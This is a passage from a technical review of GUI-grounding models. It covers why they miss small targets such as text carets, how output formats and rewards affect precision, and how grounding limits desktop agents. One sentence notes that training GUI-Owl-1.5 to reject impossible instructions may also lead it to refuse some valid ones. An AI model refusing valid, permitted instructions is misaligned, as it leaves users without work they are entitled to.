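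Fine visual detail seems to matter a good deal in a blurring experiment by Jahin and Parvez, although they infer that models rely more on the overall layout than on reading labels. When they blurred the GUI-Primitives screenshots heavily, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 22.0% to 16.7%. But the model scored 14.8% even when it saw a different screenshot, so only about 7 points of its accuracy depended on seeing the right one. Blurring removed about 5 of those 7 points, though it affects icons and edges as well as text.

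The leading models on PointerBench hit words far more often than caret positions. Shared wording between the instruction and the screen can't explain this difference, because an instruction to place the caret after a word also quotes that word.

### Visual detail and coordinate steps

A model could miss small targets because its input is too coarse or because the coordinates it can output are too far apart. The table compares both limits with the targets in the opening example, on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen.

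| Item | Size in pixels |
|---|---|
| "Save" button | 88 × 32 |
| Range of clicks that puts the caret in one letter gap | about 8 × 20 |
| Blinking caret line | 1 to 2 wide |
| One step on a 0-to-1000 grid | 1.92 × 1.08 |
| One visual token in GUI-Actor (2025) | 28 × 28 |
| One visual token in PixelOne (November 2026) | 32 × 32 |
| One visual token if the model is limited to 280 | about 86 × 86 |

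A grid step is about as wide as the blinking text cursor, but the range in which a click hits the target is about four steps wide. If a model locates the middle of that range and rounds to the nearest grid value, its horizontal error is at most half a step, or 0.96 pixels, so the click would still hit. Even on a screen 5,120 pixels wide, the largest rounding error is 2.56 pixels, which is within the 4 pixels allowed.

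Rounding can force a miss only if the target is narrower than one step. The chance that a grid value falls inside a target w pixels wide is then:

chance = w / 1.92

For a one-pixel target this is 52%. Coordinate steps could therefore matter for a hairline border or an exact slider value, but they don't explain most missed carets. On PointerBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave coordinates on such a grid and, after conversion to pixels, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave pixel coordinates directly.

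Visual tokens are much coarser than grid steps. The caret's range has about 16% of the area of a 32 by 32 pixel token. Large tokens make precision harder but don't rule it out, because each token is a long list of numbers that can also carry information about where things are inside its square.

Shrinking the screenshot removes detail before the model sees it. With a limit of one megapixel, a 1920 by 1080 screen shrinks to about 70% of its width and height, which narrows the caret's range from 8 pixels to 5.6. A 5120 by 2880 screen shrinks to 26%, which leaves about 2 pixels. In *PixelOne*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran several grounders with different image size limits.

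| Model | Image limit | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 9,800 tokens | 93.2% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| GUI-Swift-4B | Lower, varies by image | 89.0% | 45.9% | 29.2% |
| GUI-Decisions-2B | About 1 megapixel | 79.2% | 28.2% | 14.0% |
| GUI-Decisions-31B | 280 tokens | 88.7% | 33.9% | 12.0% |

GUI-Swift-4B, adapted from GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, scored only 4 points lower than the original on ScreenSpot-v2, where most targets are large, but 37 points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro. GUI-Decisions-31B, the largest model in the table, hit only 12.0% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets. Besides their image limits, the last three models differ from the others in that they give their coordinates in a single step and had fairly little extra training. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if shrinking the image removes small targets.

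*GUI-Lens* (2026) also notes that a model may recognize a control without locating it precisely enough to click. Its method of repeatedly cropping and enlarging the screen raised ScreenSpot-Pro scores by up to 9.3 times. The models also received the positions of detected text and components, so the enlargement may not account for the whole gain.

Resolution matters less on ordinary screens, where zooming helped little in Kwak and colleagues' experiment. PointerBench's screenshots are small enough that the leading models receive them at full size, yet those models still missed many carets. Target size alone doesn't explain the misses either, since the same models hit most of the thin spreadsheet borders.

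### Coordinates written as text

Models that write coordinates usually learn by predicting the next token. The standard training penalty, cross-entropy loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it doesn't depend on how far a wrong coordinate is from the correct one.

Suppose the correct horizontal value is 502 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. If the other 0.9 goes to 503, the likely click is about 2 pixels off. If it goes to 903, the likely click is about 770 pixels off. The loss is 2.30 in both cases. *R-VLM* (2025) criticizes this kind of training because the loss doesn't reflect how good a predicted location is. The loss doesn't encode that 502 and 503 are neighbours, though a model can still learn this from many examples.

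### GUI-Actor: choosing a patch

*GUI-Actor* (2025), from Microsoft and two universities, avoids written coordinates. The model produces a special token where the coordinates would normally go, and an added component compares this token with every patch of the screenshot. If z represents the special token, zᵢ represents patch i, and both are lists of d numbers, the patch's score and its share of the model's attention are:

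αᵢ = (z · zᵢ) / √d

aᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / sum of exp(αⱼ) over all patches

The patches with the largest shares are the candidates for the click. In training, every patch that touches the target box counts as correct, so the model doesn't have to reproduce one particular point.

The GUI-Actor team also trained two versions that write coordinates, using the same base model (Qwen2-VL-7B) and the same data.

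| Version | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a point | 85.1% | 87.0% | 15.6% |
| Writes a box | 84.4% | 84.4% | 13.8% |
| Chooses patches | 88.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% |
| Chooses patches, base model unchanged | 73.5% | 74.9% | 22.9% |

Choosing patches instead of writing a point raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are tiny, and by 3 on ScreenSpot. ScreenSpot left less room for improvement, so the gains are closer when measured as a share of misses removed, at 30% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 21% on ScreenSpot. Target size may not explain all of the remaining difference, because the two tests also differ in software and screen resolution, and the team doesn't report accuracy by target size.

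The last row is good evidence that writing coordinates can be an obstacle. The team froze the base model and trained only the added parts, about 100 million parameters, yet this version beat the fully trained models that write coordinates on ScreenSpot-Pro. The base model must already have held useful information about where controls are, although it scored only 1.6% when it had to write coordinates.

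Better training can overcome much of this obstacle. UI-TARS-7B has the same base model and writes coordinates, but its developers trained it on more data, and it scored 35.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. That reduces GUI-Actor's lead from 25 points to 5. The lead can't come from a penalty based on distance, because GUI-Actor's training penalizes a patch beside the target as much as one across the screen. GUI-Actor probably leads because it can match the instruction to the image directly, without converting the match into numbers.

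Patches are also too coarse for placing a caret. If the gap between two letters is an 8 by 20 pixel target at a random position relative to the patches, the centre of a 28 by 28 pixel patch lands inside it only about 20% of the time. GUI-Actor can combine neighbouring patches to find a point between them, but the paper acknowledges that icons smaller than 10 by 10 pixels remain difficult.

The output method doesn't explain why models hit text more often than icons. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor-7B hit 55.8% of text targets and 16.4% of icons. UI-TARS-7B hit 47.8% and 16.2%, so nearly all of GUI-Actor-7B's lead came from text.

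### PixelOne: choosing a pixel

PixelOne adds the step that GUI-Actor lacks. It processes the screenshot at full size, chooses one 32-by-32-pixel token, then scores the 1,024 pixels inside it and clicks the highest-scoring one.

To train PixelOne, Tian and colleagues first built a "teacher" that finds a target by choosing a row and column on a grid, zooming in, and repeating. PixelOne learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from a single view of the whole screen.

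| Model | How it gives a position | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Writes coordinates | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| PixelOne-35B | Chooses a pixel | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B | Chooses a pixel | 72.0% | 76.9% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Writes coordinates | 72.0% | 78.2% |

The OSWorld-G figures cover only the 510 examples that have a target. PixelOne-Pro, a version with more training that updated the whole model, beat the Qwen model of the same size by 12 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but was about level with it on OSWorld-G. UI-Venus-2-9B, a smaller model that writes coordinates, matched PixelOne-Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro and scored slightly higher on OSWorld-G, so writing coordinates does not put a fixed limit on precision.

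An earlier 35-billion-parameter version of PixelOne missed more often by choosing the wrong area of the screen than by choosing the wrong pixel within the right area. Of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro targets, it chose a token containing part of the target for 1,075, and then the right pixel for 890 of those. About 73% of its misses came from choosing the wrong token and 27% from choosing the wrong pixel within the right one. Because it usually found the right pixel once it had the right token, tokens evidently carry usable information about position inside their squares.

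Some remaining errors arise when the model picks its final point. Suppose ten pixels inside the target each have a probability of 0.09, and one pixel outside has 0.10. The model puts 90% of its probability on the target but still clicks outside it. Tian and colleagues changed the training to penalize this kind of mistake while keeping the choice of token fixed, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 4.1 points.

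The paper also reports results by target size, but only for different ways of training PixelOne. For targets with the area of one to four tokens, equivalent to squares 32 to 64 pixels wide, starting from the teacher and learning its probabilities added 11.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9.0 for the larger one. The published scores imply gains of about 6.9 and 3.8 points across all targets, so this training helped more on fairly small targets than on average. These targets are still far larger than the gap between two letters. Every version chose pixels, so the comparison doesn't show whether that works better than writing coordinates for small targets.

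### Few examples of words and letters

Web pages are a convenient source of training data because their code gives the position of each element. Liao and colleagues point out that the code gives boxes for buttons, links and whole paragraphs, but not for a sentence or a few words inside a paragraph. A model trained on this data therefore sees many examples of finding a named link and almost none of finding the gap after the third word of a paragraph.

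The screenshots also contain little text. Liao and colleagues counted text tags, the code that marks paragraphs and headings, in UGround, a large collection of web pages. Only 7,991 screenshots, or 0.72%, had more than 25 tags, and 60 had more than 100. The count is only a rough measure of text, because a single tag can hold a long paragraph. The rest of the published table implies about 0.8% rather than 0.72%.

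The shortage affects other models too. UGround supplied about 8 million of the 9.6 million elements in GUI-Actor's training data. PixelOne's first training set came from web pages and desktop screens, and the team limited hyperlinks to 60% of its targets. Most links are visible text, so even with that limit, the model may have had much more practice with words than with icons or sliders.

Comparing GUI-Actor-7B with JEDI-7B suggests that training data can matter more than output format. Both have versions based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GUI-Actor, which chooses patches of the screenshot, scored 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro in Tian and colleagues' test, while JEDI, which writes coordinates, scored 39.5%. But JEDI did better on OSWorld-G, where its published score works out at about 59% and GUI-Actor hit 46.1% of the 510 targets.

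JEDI had trained on the positions of individual characters, recorded by scripts in programs such as Word, and this may have helped it on OSWorld-G. But it had also trained on screenshots from OSWorld, and GUI-Actor has no published scores by category. The reversal could therefore come from JEDI's familiarity with the software.

The best evidence comes from Liao and colleagues' own training experiment. Training on examples of text selection more than doubled the smaller JEDI model's rate of exact selections, so a lack of suitable examples had clearly held it back. Whether the same is true of Claude or GPT is unknown, because their developers don't publish the training data.

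### Weak position signals inside the model

A model could also recognize both objects but lose information about where they are. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Semantics* that the visual tokens drown out information about position. They studied LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older general model that divides each image into 576 tokens.

The team first shuffled the image tokens before they entered the language model. Accuracy on four sets of questions about images fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points. The drop may have been small because the questions did not require much knowledge of position. Accuracy fell by at most 8.5 points even when the team retrained the model with a single token for the whole image. Shuffled tokens may also still carry some information about position from the image encoder, which produces them.

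Qi and colleagues then measured each token's norm, which is the length of its list of numbers when treated as an arrow. Text tokens had norms of about 0.3 to 1, and visual tokens about 10 to 1,000. Before scaling, the attention between two tokens depends on:

score = |q| × |k| × cos φ / √d

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of two vectors derived from the tokens, and φ is the angle between them. The model encodes each token's position in the sequence by rotating its vector, which changes the angle but not the length. Qi and colleagues argue that very long visual vectors would dominate the scores, so during training the model learns to give visual tokens less weight. This also weakens the effect of their positions.

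To test the idea, researchers retrained the model with visual tokens scaled down to the size of text tokens. In another version, they also added features from earlier layers of the image encoder, which keep more local detail. They used 3,000 questions about simple coloured shapes.

| Questions | Original model | Scaled tokens | Scaled tokens and earlier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the image, such as the colour at the bottom | 76.3% | 79.6% | 83.4% |
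| Relation between shapes, such as whether one is below another | 36.9% | 39.0% | 46.2% |
| All | 56.6% | 59.3% | 64.8% |

Scaling alone added 2.7 points overall and 2.1 on relations, though the gain on relations could be due to chance. Adding the earlier features helped more. The results therefore support lost visual detail as an explanation at least as strongly as oversized tokens.

Qi and colleagues used photographs and drawn shapes, not screenshots, and their model didn't have to click anything. Jahin and Parvez mention the theory as a possible cause of the failures on GUI-Primitives but didn't measure or change token norms. They tried to shift Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal activity towards the pattern it showed on correctly answered items, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. That intervention wasn't designed to restore position information, so it doesn't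 rule the theory out.

Models hit most of the named targets on GUI-Perturbed, so they can't have lost all information about position. A partial loss could still make spatial instructions harder, because the model has to compare the positions of several elements instead of reporting the position of one. To test this directly, researchers could scale the visual tokens in a screen-trained model, retrain it, and check whether accuracy rises more for targets described by position than for the same targets named in the instruction.

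## What training and zooming have done to the gap

If models place carets badly because they have had too little training on words and letters as targets, more of that training should raise fine-grained manipulation scores more than text-matching scores. Other remedies can be judged by the same comparison, since a method that raises both scores equally improves grounding but doesn't narrow the gap. Since 2025, most attempts have changed the training data or the reward, or given the model a second look at the screen.

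### JEDI's synthetic examples

Xie and colleagues made about 4 million training examples for their JEDI models, most of them from screens that software had generated or labelled:

- **Icons (about 450,000 examples).** The team collected icons from public code and websites, and extracted others from the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software. Language models described each icon, and JEDI learned to find it from the description.
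- **Components (1.2 million).** The team took example code for sliders, tables, tabs and other controls from libraries that web developers use. Language models adapted the code to particular purposes, such as a slider for an air conditioner. A web application then drew each control and recorded the position of every part. Few of these libraries cover spreadsheet cells or resizable text boxes, so the team took those from real websites and files.
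- **Layouts (2.3 million).** Some came from design templates in which designers had already marked each element. Others were screenshots of agents at work, with boxes drawn by detection software called OmniParser.

JEDI also trained on about 1.8 million examples from earlier collections and 1.5 million that the team annotated or augmented. The table therefore shows the effect of the whole mixture on OSWorld-G, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model before this training and JEDI-7B as the model after it.

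| Category | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | JEDI-7B | Gain in points | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 45.6% | 65.9% | 20.3 | 37% |
| Layout understanding | 41.9% | 57.7% | 15.8 | 27% |
| Element recognition | 32.7% | 55.5% | 22.8 | 34% |
| Fine-grained manipulation | 18.1% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 35% |

Fine-grained manipulation improved most, and its gap to text matching fell from 27.5 to 19.0 points. But the training removed just over a third of the misses in both categories, so by that measure it helped them about equally. The 8.5-point drop could also be due to chance. Its margin of error would be about 13 points if the four scores were independent, but is probably smaller because both models answered the same examples. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the gap fell less, from 28.0 to 23.1 points.

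Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, keeping the number of training steps the same. Accuracy was still rising at 100%. It rose more steadily when they mixed icons, components and layouts than when they increased only one kind of data. They report only overall accuracy here, so these results don't show whether more component data would close the gap for small targets.

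### Training on instructions about position

The *MAI-UI Technical Report* tried to vary the wording of its training instructions by having language models describe each target in four ways: by its appearance, its function, its location and the user's purpose. The grounding model learned to write such a description before giving coordinates, and reinforcement learning then encouraged it to choose a useful one.

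On UI-Vision, MAI-UI-32B improved on its base model, Qwen3-VL-32B, with every kind of instruction. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 59.1% on basic instructions and from 14.7% to 26.9% on spatial ones. Both rose by about 80% in relative terms, so spatial accuracy stayed at roughly 45% of basic accuracy. Training on descriptions of location evidently didn't help with spatial instructions more than with basic ones. In the smaller experiment with perturbed web pages, training that also included spatial instructions brought no gain.

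In Shi and colleagues' BiGrounder, the model writes an instruction for a known target, then tries to find the target from that instruction. It earns a reward for the instruction only if the wording stays close to the original meaning and at least one of four attempts hits the target.

One test of BiGrounder used four instructions with the same meaning for each OSWorld-G-Refine element. For Qwen3-VL-4B, BiGrounder's base model, the share of elements it hit with at least one wording was 17.4 points higher than the share it hit with all four. For BiGrounder, the difference was 14.8 points. The training made the model somewhat less sensitive to wording, but the test didn't compare naming a target with describing its position.

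### Rewarding a click

In ordinary supervised training, a grounder learns to reproduce one point, usually the target's centre. Clicking anywhere else inside the target would work just as well, but the training treats it as an error. *GTA1* (Yang et al., 2025) avoids this by using reinforcement learning. The model gives several answers to the same instruction, and each answer n earns a click reward rₙ of 1 if it hits the target box and 0 if it misses.

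The training then compares each reward with the others in the group:

Aₙ = (rₙ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers hit the target, A is about +1.73 for each hit and about −0.58 for each miss.

When every answer in a group misses, there is no difference between them to learn from. This is a particular problem for small targets. A model that hits the gap between two letters 5% of the time will miss with all eight answers in about two thirds of groups.

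*GUI-G²* replaces the yes-or-no reward with a graded one. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method treats an element as a continuous Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on the target. For an answer at (x, y) and a target centred at (cₓ, c_y), the reward for position has the form:

r = exp( −½ [ (x − cₓ)² / σₓ² + (y − c_y)² / σ_y² ] )

The widths σₓ and σ_y grow with the target box. Suppose they are half its width and height. A click 4 pixels past the right edge of the 88-pixel "Save" button then scores 0.55, where the click reward would be 0. A click 4 pixels past the edge of an 8-pixel letter gap scores only 0.14, and one 30 pixels away scores almost 0. A graded reward can therefore help a model correct a near miss, but it gives almost no guidance to a model that clicks the middle of a long word instead of the gap.

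### What the rewards did to each category

GTA1's published OSWorld-G percentages match a breakdown that puts each example in only one category, which leaves 19 text-matching examples instead of more than 250. GTA1-7B's text score of 42.1% was 8 out of 19, which explains why the model seemed to be an exception to the usual pattern.

The table converts the percentages back to numbers of correct answers. GTA1-7B started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and GTA1-32B from OpenCUA-32B.

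| Models and instructions | Text (19) | Elements (134) | Layout (225) | Fine manipulation (132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B → GTA1-7B, original | 7 → 8 | 84 → 88 | 140 → 141 | 67 → 74 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B → GTA1-7B, rewritten | 10 → 12 | 101 → 110 | 163 → 167 | 88 → 93 |
| OpenCUA-32B → GTA1-32B, rewritten | 12 → 12 | 107 → 112 | 191 → 190 | 82 → 93 |

Fine manipulation makes up about a quarter of the targets. It accounts for 7 of the 13 extra hits in the first row and 11 of the 15 in the third, but only 5 of the 20 in the second. The click reward may help fine manipulation more than other skills, but the counts are small, and 19 text examples are too few to measure the gap.

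The training data could have held back progress on placing carets. Yang and colleagues discarded examples whose target box didn't sufficiently overlap any element found by OmniParser. This filter removes badly placed boxes, but it would probably also remove a correct box around the gap between two letters, since that gap isn't an interface element.

UI-Venus-7B offers a comparison with many more text examples. Its developers trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also with reinforcement learning. Text matching rose from 45.6% to 74.6% and fine manipulation from 18.1% to 45.5%, so the gap stayed about the same.

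More complicated rewards have not clearly worked better. When Yang and colleagues also rewarded their model for drawing an accurate box, its score on the rewritten OSWorld-G instructions fell from 67.7% to 59.2%. The MAI-UI team tried graded rewards but kept the click reward because the results were similar.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-G²-7B hit 64.8% of text targets and 19.5% of icons. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hit 39.9% and 7.6%. Text gained about 25 points and icons about 12, so the gap between them widened. These gains reflect the whole training run, including its data, so they can't be attributed to the Gaussian reward alone.

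Xie, Tian and colleagues dealt with groups of failed answers differently. Before reinforcement learning, they trained GroundGUI with a frozen copy of itself that was given the screenshot with the correct box marked. The copy corrected each part of GroundGUI's answer, with the most weight on the hundreds digit and the least on the last digit. This weighting makes sense for avoiding large errors, but a change in the last digit is often enough to move the cursor from one letter to the next.

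The combined method raised GroundGUI's OSWorld-G score from 64.9% to 65.4%, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 64.0%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The finished model scored 8.0 points higher than its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on text matching and 9.5 points higher on fine manipulation. Most of this gain probably came from the earlier supervised training.

### A second look at the screen

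Zooming needs no extra training. MAI-UI first predicts a point on the whole screenshot. The software cuts out a window around it, half as wide and half as high as the screen, and enlarges the window to the original size. The model then predicts again, and the software converts the answer back:

x on the screen = left edge of the window + x in the enlarged window / 2

The vertical position works the same way. Suppose the first prediction on a 1920 by 1080 screen is (600, 400). The window starts at (120, 130), so a second answer of (1010, 560) becomes (625, 410).

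In the enlarged window, an 8-pixel letter gap is 16 pixels wide. Each visual token covers a quarter as much of the screen as before, and each coordinate step covers half the distance. Enlargement can't add detail the screenshot never had, but it can restore detail lost when the software shrank the image for the first look. If the first prediction is more than 480 pixels too far left or right, or 270 too high or low, the target is usually outside the window and the model can't find it on the second look.

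Zooming raised MAI-UI-32B's overall OSWorld-G score from 67.6% to 70.9%. The table shows the effect on all three model sizes.

| Model | Text matching | Fine-grained manipulation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-2B | 62.8% → 66.7% | 40.3% → 44.3% | 22.5 → 22.4 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 72.0% → 72.8% | 51.0% → 56.4% | 21.0 → 16.4 |
| MAI-UI-32B | 73.6% → 78.5% | 57.7% → 62.4% | 15.9 → 16.1 |

Fine manipulation scores rose by 4 to 5 points for every model, but text matching scores rose by nearly as much for two of them. A larger view seems to help models find the right words as well as hit small targets.

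On the high-resolution screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, zooming raised scores much more on icons than on text. MAI-UI-32B gained 10.9 points on icons and 2.4 on text, while GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, from *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, gained 13.4 and 3.7. The larger gains on icons are partly because the models had missed far more icons to begin with. Even with zooming, they scored 23 to 31 points lower on icons than on text.

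*GUI-Spotlight* trains a model to narrow its view to smaller regions, over as many steps as it needs, before clicking. The model's spatial accuracy on UI-Vision was still less than a third of its basic accuracy, so repeated narrowing did not close the spatial gap. A narrow crop might even lower spatial accuracy if it removes the landmark. MAI-UI's wider window usually keeps nearby landmarks in view, which may be why its second look helped on spatial instructions.

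With multi-view prediction (MVP), the model predicts where to click for the same instruction on several crops of the screenshot. The software converts these predictions to positions on the full screen, finds the tightest cluster and clicks its centre. On PointerBench, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average score by 8.6 points.

Averaging helps most when errors are random. If n predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of s pixels, the error of their average has a standard deviation of s / √n. Suppose s is 6 pixels and a click can be off by up to 4 pixels on either side. One prediction would land in that range about half the time, and the average of four would about 82% of the time.

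But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the predictions share. A model that always clicks the middle of the word will do so in every crop. That may be why Qwen3-VL-32B missed most of PointerBench's single characters even with MVP.

### OSWorld-G scores from 2025 to 2026

The first table uses the original instructions. "Gap" is text matching minus fine-grained manipulation, in points.

| Model | Date | Overall | Text matching | Fine-grained manipulation | Gap |
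|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Early 2025 | 31.4% | 45.6% | 18.1% | 27.5 |
| JEDI-7B | May 2025 | 54.1% | 65.9% | 46.9% | 19.0 |
| UI-Venus-7B | August 2025 | 58.8% | 74.6% | 45.5% | 29.1 |
| UI-Venus-72B | August 2025 | 70.4% | 82.1% | 64.4% | 17.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | August 2025 | 55.9% | 64.8% | 41.0% | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | October 2025 | 54.8% | 69.0% | 47.7% | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | October 2025 | 60.6% | 72.8% | 51.7% | 21.1 |
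| MAI-UI-32B | December 2025 | 67.6% | 73.6% | 57.7% | 15.9 |
| MAI-UI-32B with zooming | December 2025 | 70.9% | 78.5% | 62.4% | 16.1 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | February 2026 | 52.8% | 49.3% | 52.4% | −3.1 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | February 2026 | 65.8% | 67.8% | 65.5% | 2.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | February 2026 | 66.8% | 68.2% | 62.1% | 6.1 |
| GroundGUI-8B | October 2026 | 65.4% | 77.0% | 57.2% | 19.8 |

The second table uses the rewritten instructions.

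| Model | Overall | Text matching | Fine-grained manipulation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% | 73.9% | 54.4% | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.0% | 77.4% | 57.7% | 19.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 69.3% | 73.1% | 74.8% | −1.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.7% | 68.5% | 70.1% | −1.6 |

The figures come from Xie and colleagues, the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, and Xie, Tian and colleagues. The tables leave out GTA1 because its categories are different. Only overall scores are available for the strongest recent models, including GPT-6 Astra at 86.7%.

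Overall accuracy has risen a good deal since Qwen2.5-VL, but the gap hasn't shrunk steadily. Several models from August 2025 onwards have gaps of about 20 points or more, and the gap for GroundGUI-8B, the newest model in the table, is close to JEDI-7B's. Only the GUI-Owl-1.5 models have almost no gap.

GUI-Owl-1.5 narrowed the gap partly because it gained nothing on text. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 17.8 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on fine manipulation and 1.2 points lower on text matching. The smallest GUI-Owl-1.5 model gained 12.8 points over its base on fine manipulation but lost 12.4 on text. UI-Venus-72B has a gap of 17.7 points, but it is about as good as GUI-Owl-1.5-8B at fine manipulation and much better at text.

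GUI-Owl-1.5's training also taught the models to reject impossible instructions, which may have lowered their text scores. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly refused 70.4% of these instructions, far more than earlier models. Such training may also lead a model to reject some valid instructions, though that would tend to lower its scores in other categories too.

### Do the categories contain the same examples?

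Xie and colleagues list 268 text examples and 154 fine-grained ones, but their percentages fit totals of about 261 and 149. The GUI-Owl-1.5 percentages fit about 239 and 145. Its developers may have used a later version of the labels or left some examples out.

This difference can't explain the missing gap if the smaller sets simply leave out 22 text examples and four fine-grained ones. Even if GUI-Owl-1.5-8B had hit all 22 omitted text targets and missed all four omitted fine-grained ones, its gap would still be less than 7 points. GroundGUI-8B's fine-manipulation score is also consistent with a set of 145 examples, and its gap is 19.8 points. A larger reshuffling of labels, as in the GTA1 breakdown, could matter more, but the totals for GUI-Owl-1.5 are fairly close to the original ones.

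### General skill or familiar material?

The GUI-Owl-1.5 developers built simulated programs where a model could practise dragging, scrolling, and editing documents and spreadsheets. The software checked each step, so it could produce large numbers of correct examples. This training is a plausible cause of the gains in fine manipulation, since OSWorld-G tests many of the same operations.

When the developers left this material out, the score on their own test of desktop operations fell from 75.4% to 42.0%. But that test covers the same kinds of operation as the simulated programs. They don't report the same comparison on OSWorld-G, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

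JEDI's training data overlaps more directly with the test. About a quarter of its 4 million examples come from 2,903 screenshots of agents at work, and 2,000 of those are from OSWorld, the source of the test's screenshots. Even if none of them are the exact test images, JEDI could still benefit by learning where LibreOffice puts its buttons and how large its spreadsheet cells are.

Results on other tests suggest that OSWorld-G's fine-manipulation score is a poor guide to how well a model handles text. With the original instructions, GTA1-32B hit 65.2% of the targets in that category, but it hit fewer than a quarter of PointerBench's carets. The two tests use different screens, and OSWorld-G's category includes larger targets. A model can therefore improve a lot in this category and still fail to place a cursor reliably.

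The opposite can happen too. Training on text selection clearly improved a fine-grained skill in JEDI-3B, but its overall OSWorld-G score hardly changed.

GUI-Owl-1.5-8B would be a good model to test on PointerBench's words and carets. If its gap stayed small on those unfamiliar documents, that would be much stronger evidence of general precision than its OSWorld-G scores.

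## How much the gap limits agents on whole tasks

A grounding test gives a model one attempt at one target. On a whole task, an agent can try again, use the keyboard or write a script, and it can also fail for reasons unrelated to pointing. OSWorld, the source of OSWorld-G's screenshots, tests whole tasks by checking the final state of the computer, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet, however the agent reached it.

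### Better grounders under the same planner

The most direct evidence that grounding matters comes from changing the grounder while keeping the same planner. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks completed within 15 or 100 steps.

| Planner | Grounder | 15 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aguvis-72B | 17.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | JEDI-3B | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | JEDI-7B | 22.7% | 27.0% |
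| o3 | o3 itself | 9.1% | 23.0% |
| o3 | JEDI-7B | 42.4% | 51.0% |

The GPT-4o results come from Xie and colleagues. Replacing Aguvis-72B with JEDI-7B raised the number of completed tasks by a third, although JEDI-7B is a tenth of the size. Some of that gain may be due to JEDI's training on OSWorld screenshots.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official scores, including those for o3, a later OpenAI model, on a corrected version of OSWorld from July 2025. With 100 steps, o3's success rate was 28 points higher when JEDI-7B chose the coordinates. So o3 could plan many tasks that it failed when it had to choose the coordinates itself. The two systems may also have used different prompts and software, so grounding may not explain the whole gain.

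Further improvements in grounding brought smaller gains. JEDI-7B scored 3.2 points higher than JEDI-3B on OSWorld-G but only 0.3 points higher on OSWorld. GroundNext-3B, another small grounder, reached 50.6% with o3 according to *CUA-Suite*, almost the same as JEDI-7B. A better planner helped much more. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 nearly doubled JEDI-7B's success at both step limits, though the corrections to the tasks may explain part of the increase.

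### Repeated steps and second attempts

Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of success is then:

success = pⁿ

Over 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 66.8% of tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 35.8%. A difference of three points per step nearly halves the number of completed tasks. Most OSWorld tasks are shorter, with a median of six steps according to Epoch AI. At that length, the two agents would complete 89% and 74% of tasks.

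But many misses are harmless. If an agent clicks beside a menu, the menu doesn't open, and the next screenshot shows this. Suppose the agent notices a share r of its misses and tries again with the same accuracy. Its chance of eventually getting a step right is:

q = p / (1 − r(1 − p))

| Accuracy per attempt | 20 steps, no second attempts | 20 steps, 80% of misses noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 66.8% | 92.2% |
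| 95% | 35.8% | 81.1% |

The less accurate agent benefits most, and the retries cost it less than one extra step per task on average.

The last column assumes that every noticed miss is harmless and that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, but neither is always true. A selection one letter short is much harder to notice than a closed menu, and a model that has misread the screen may click the same wrong place again. Mistakes in precise actions are therefore probably harder to recover from than mistakes in ordinary clicks, as well as more likely.

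### Poor drags cost steps more than tasks

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each kind of action helped. Its benchmark, from NVIDIA, has 305 desktop tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each attempt and judged which steps made progress. The second and third columns below give the share it judged to have done so.

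| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 109 |
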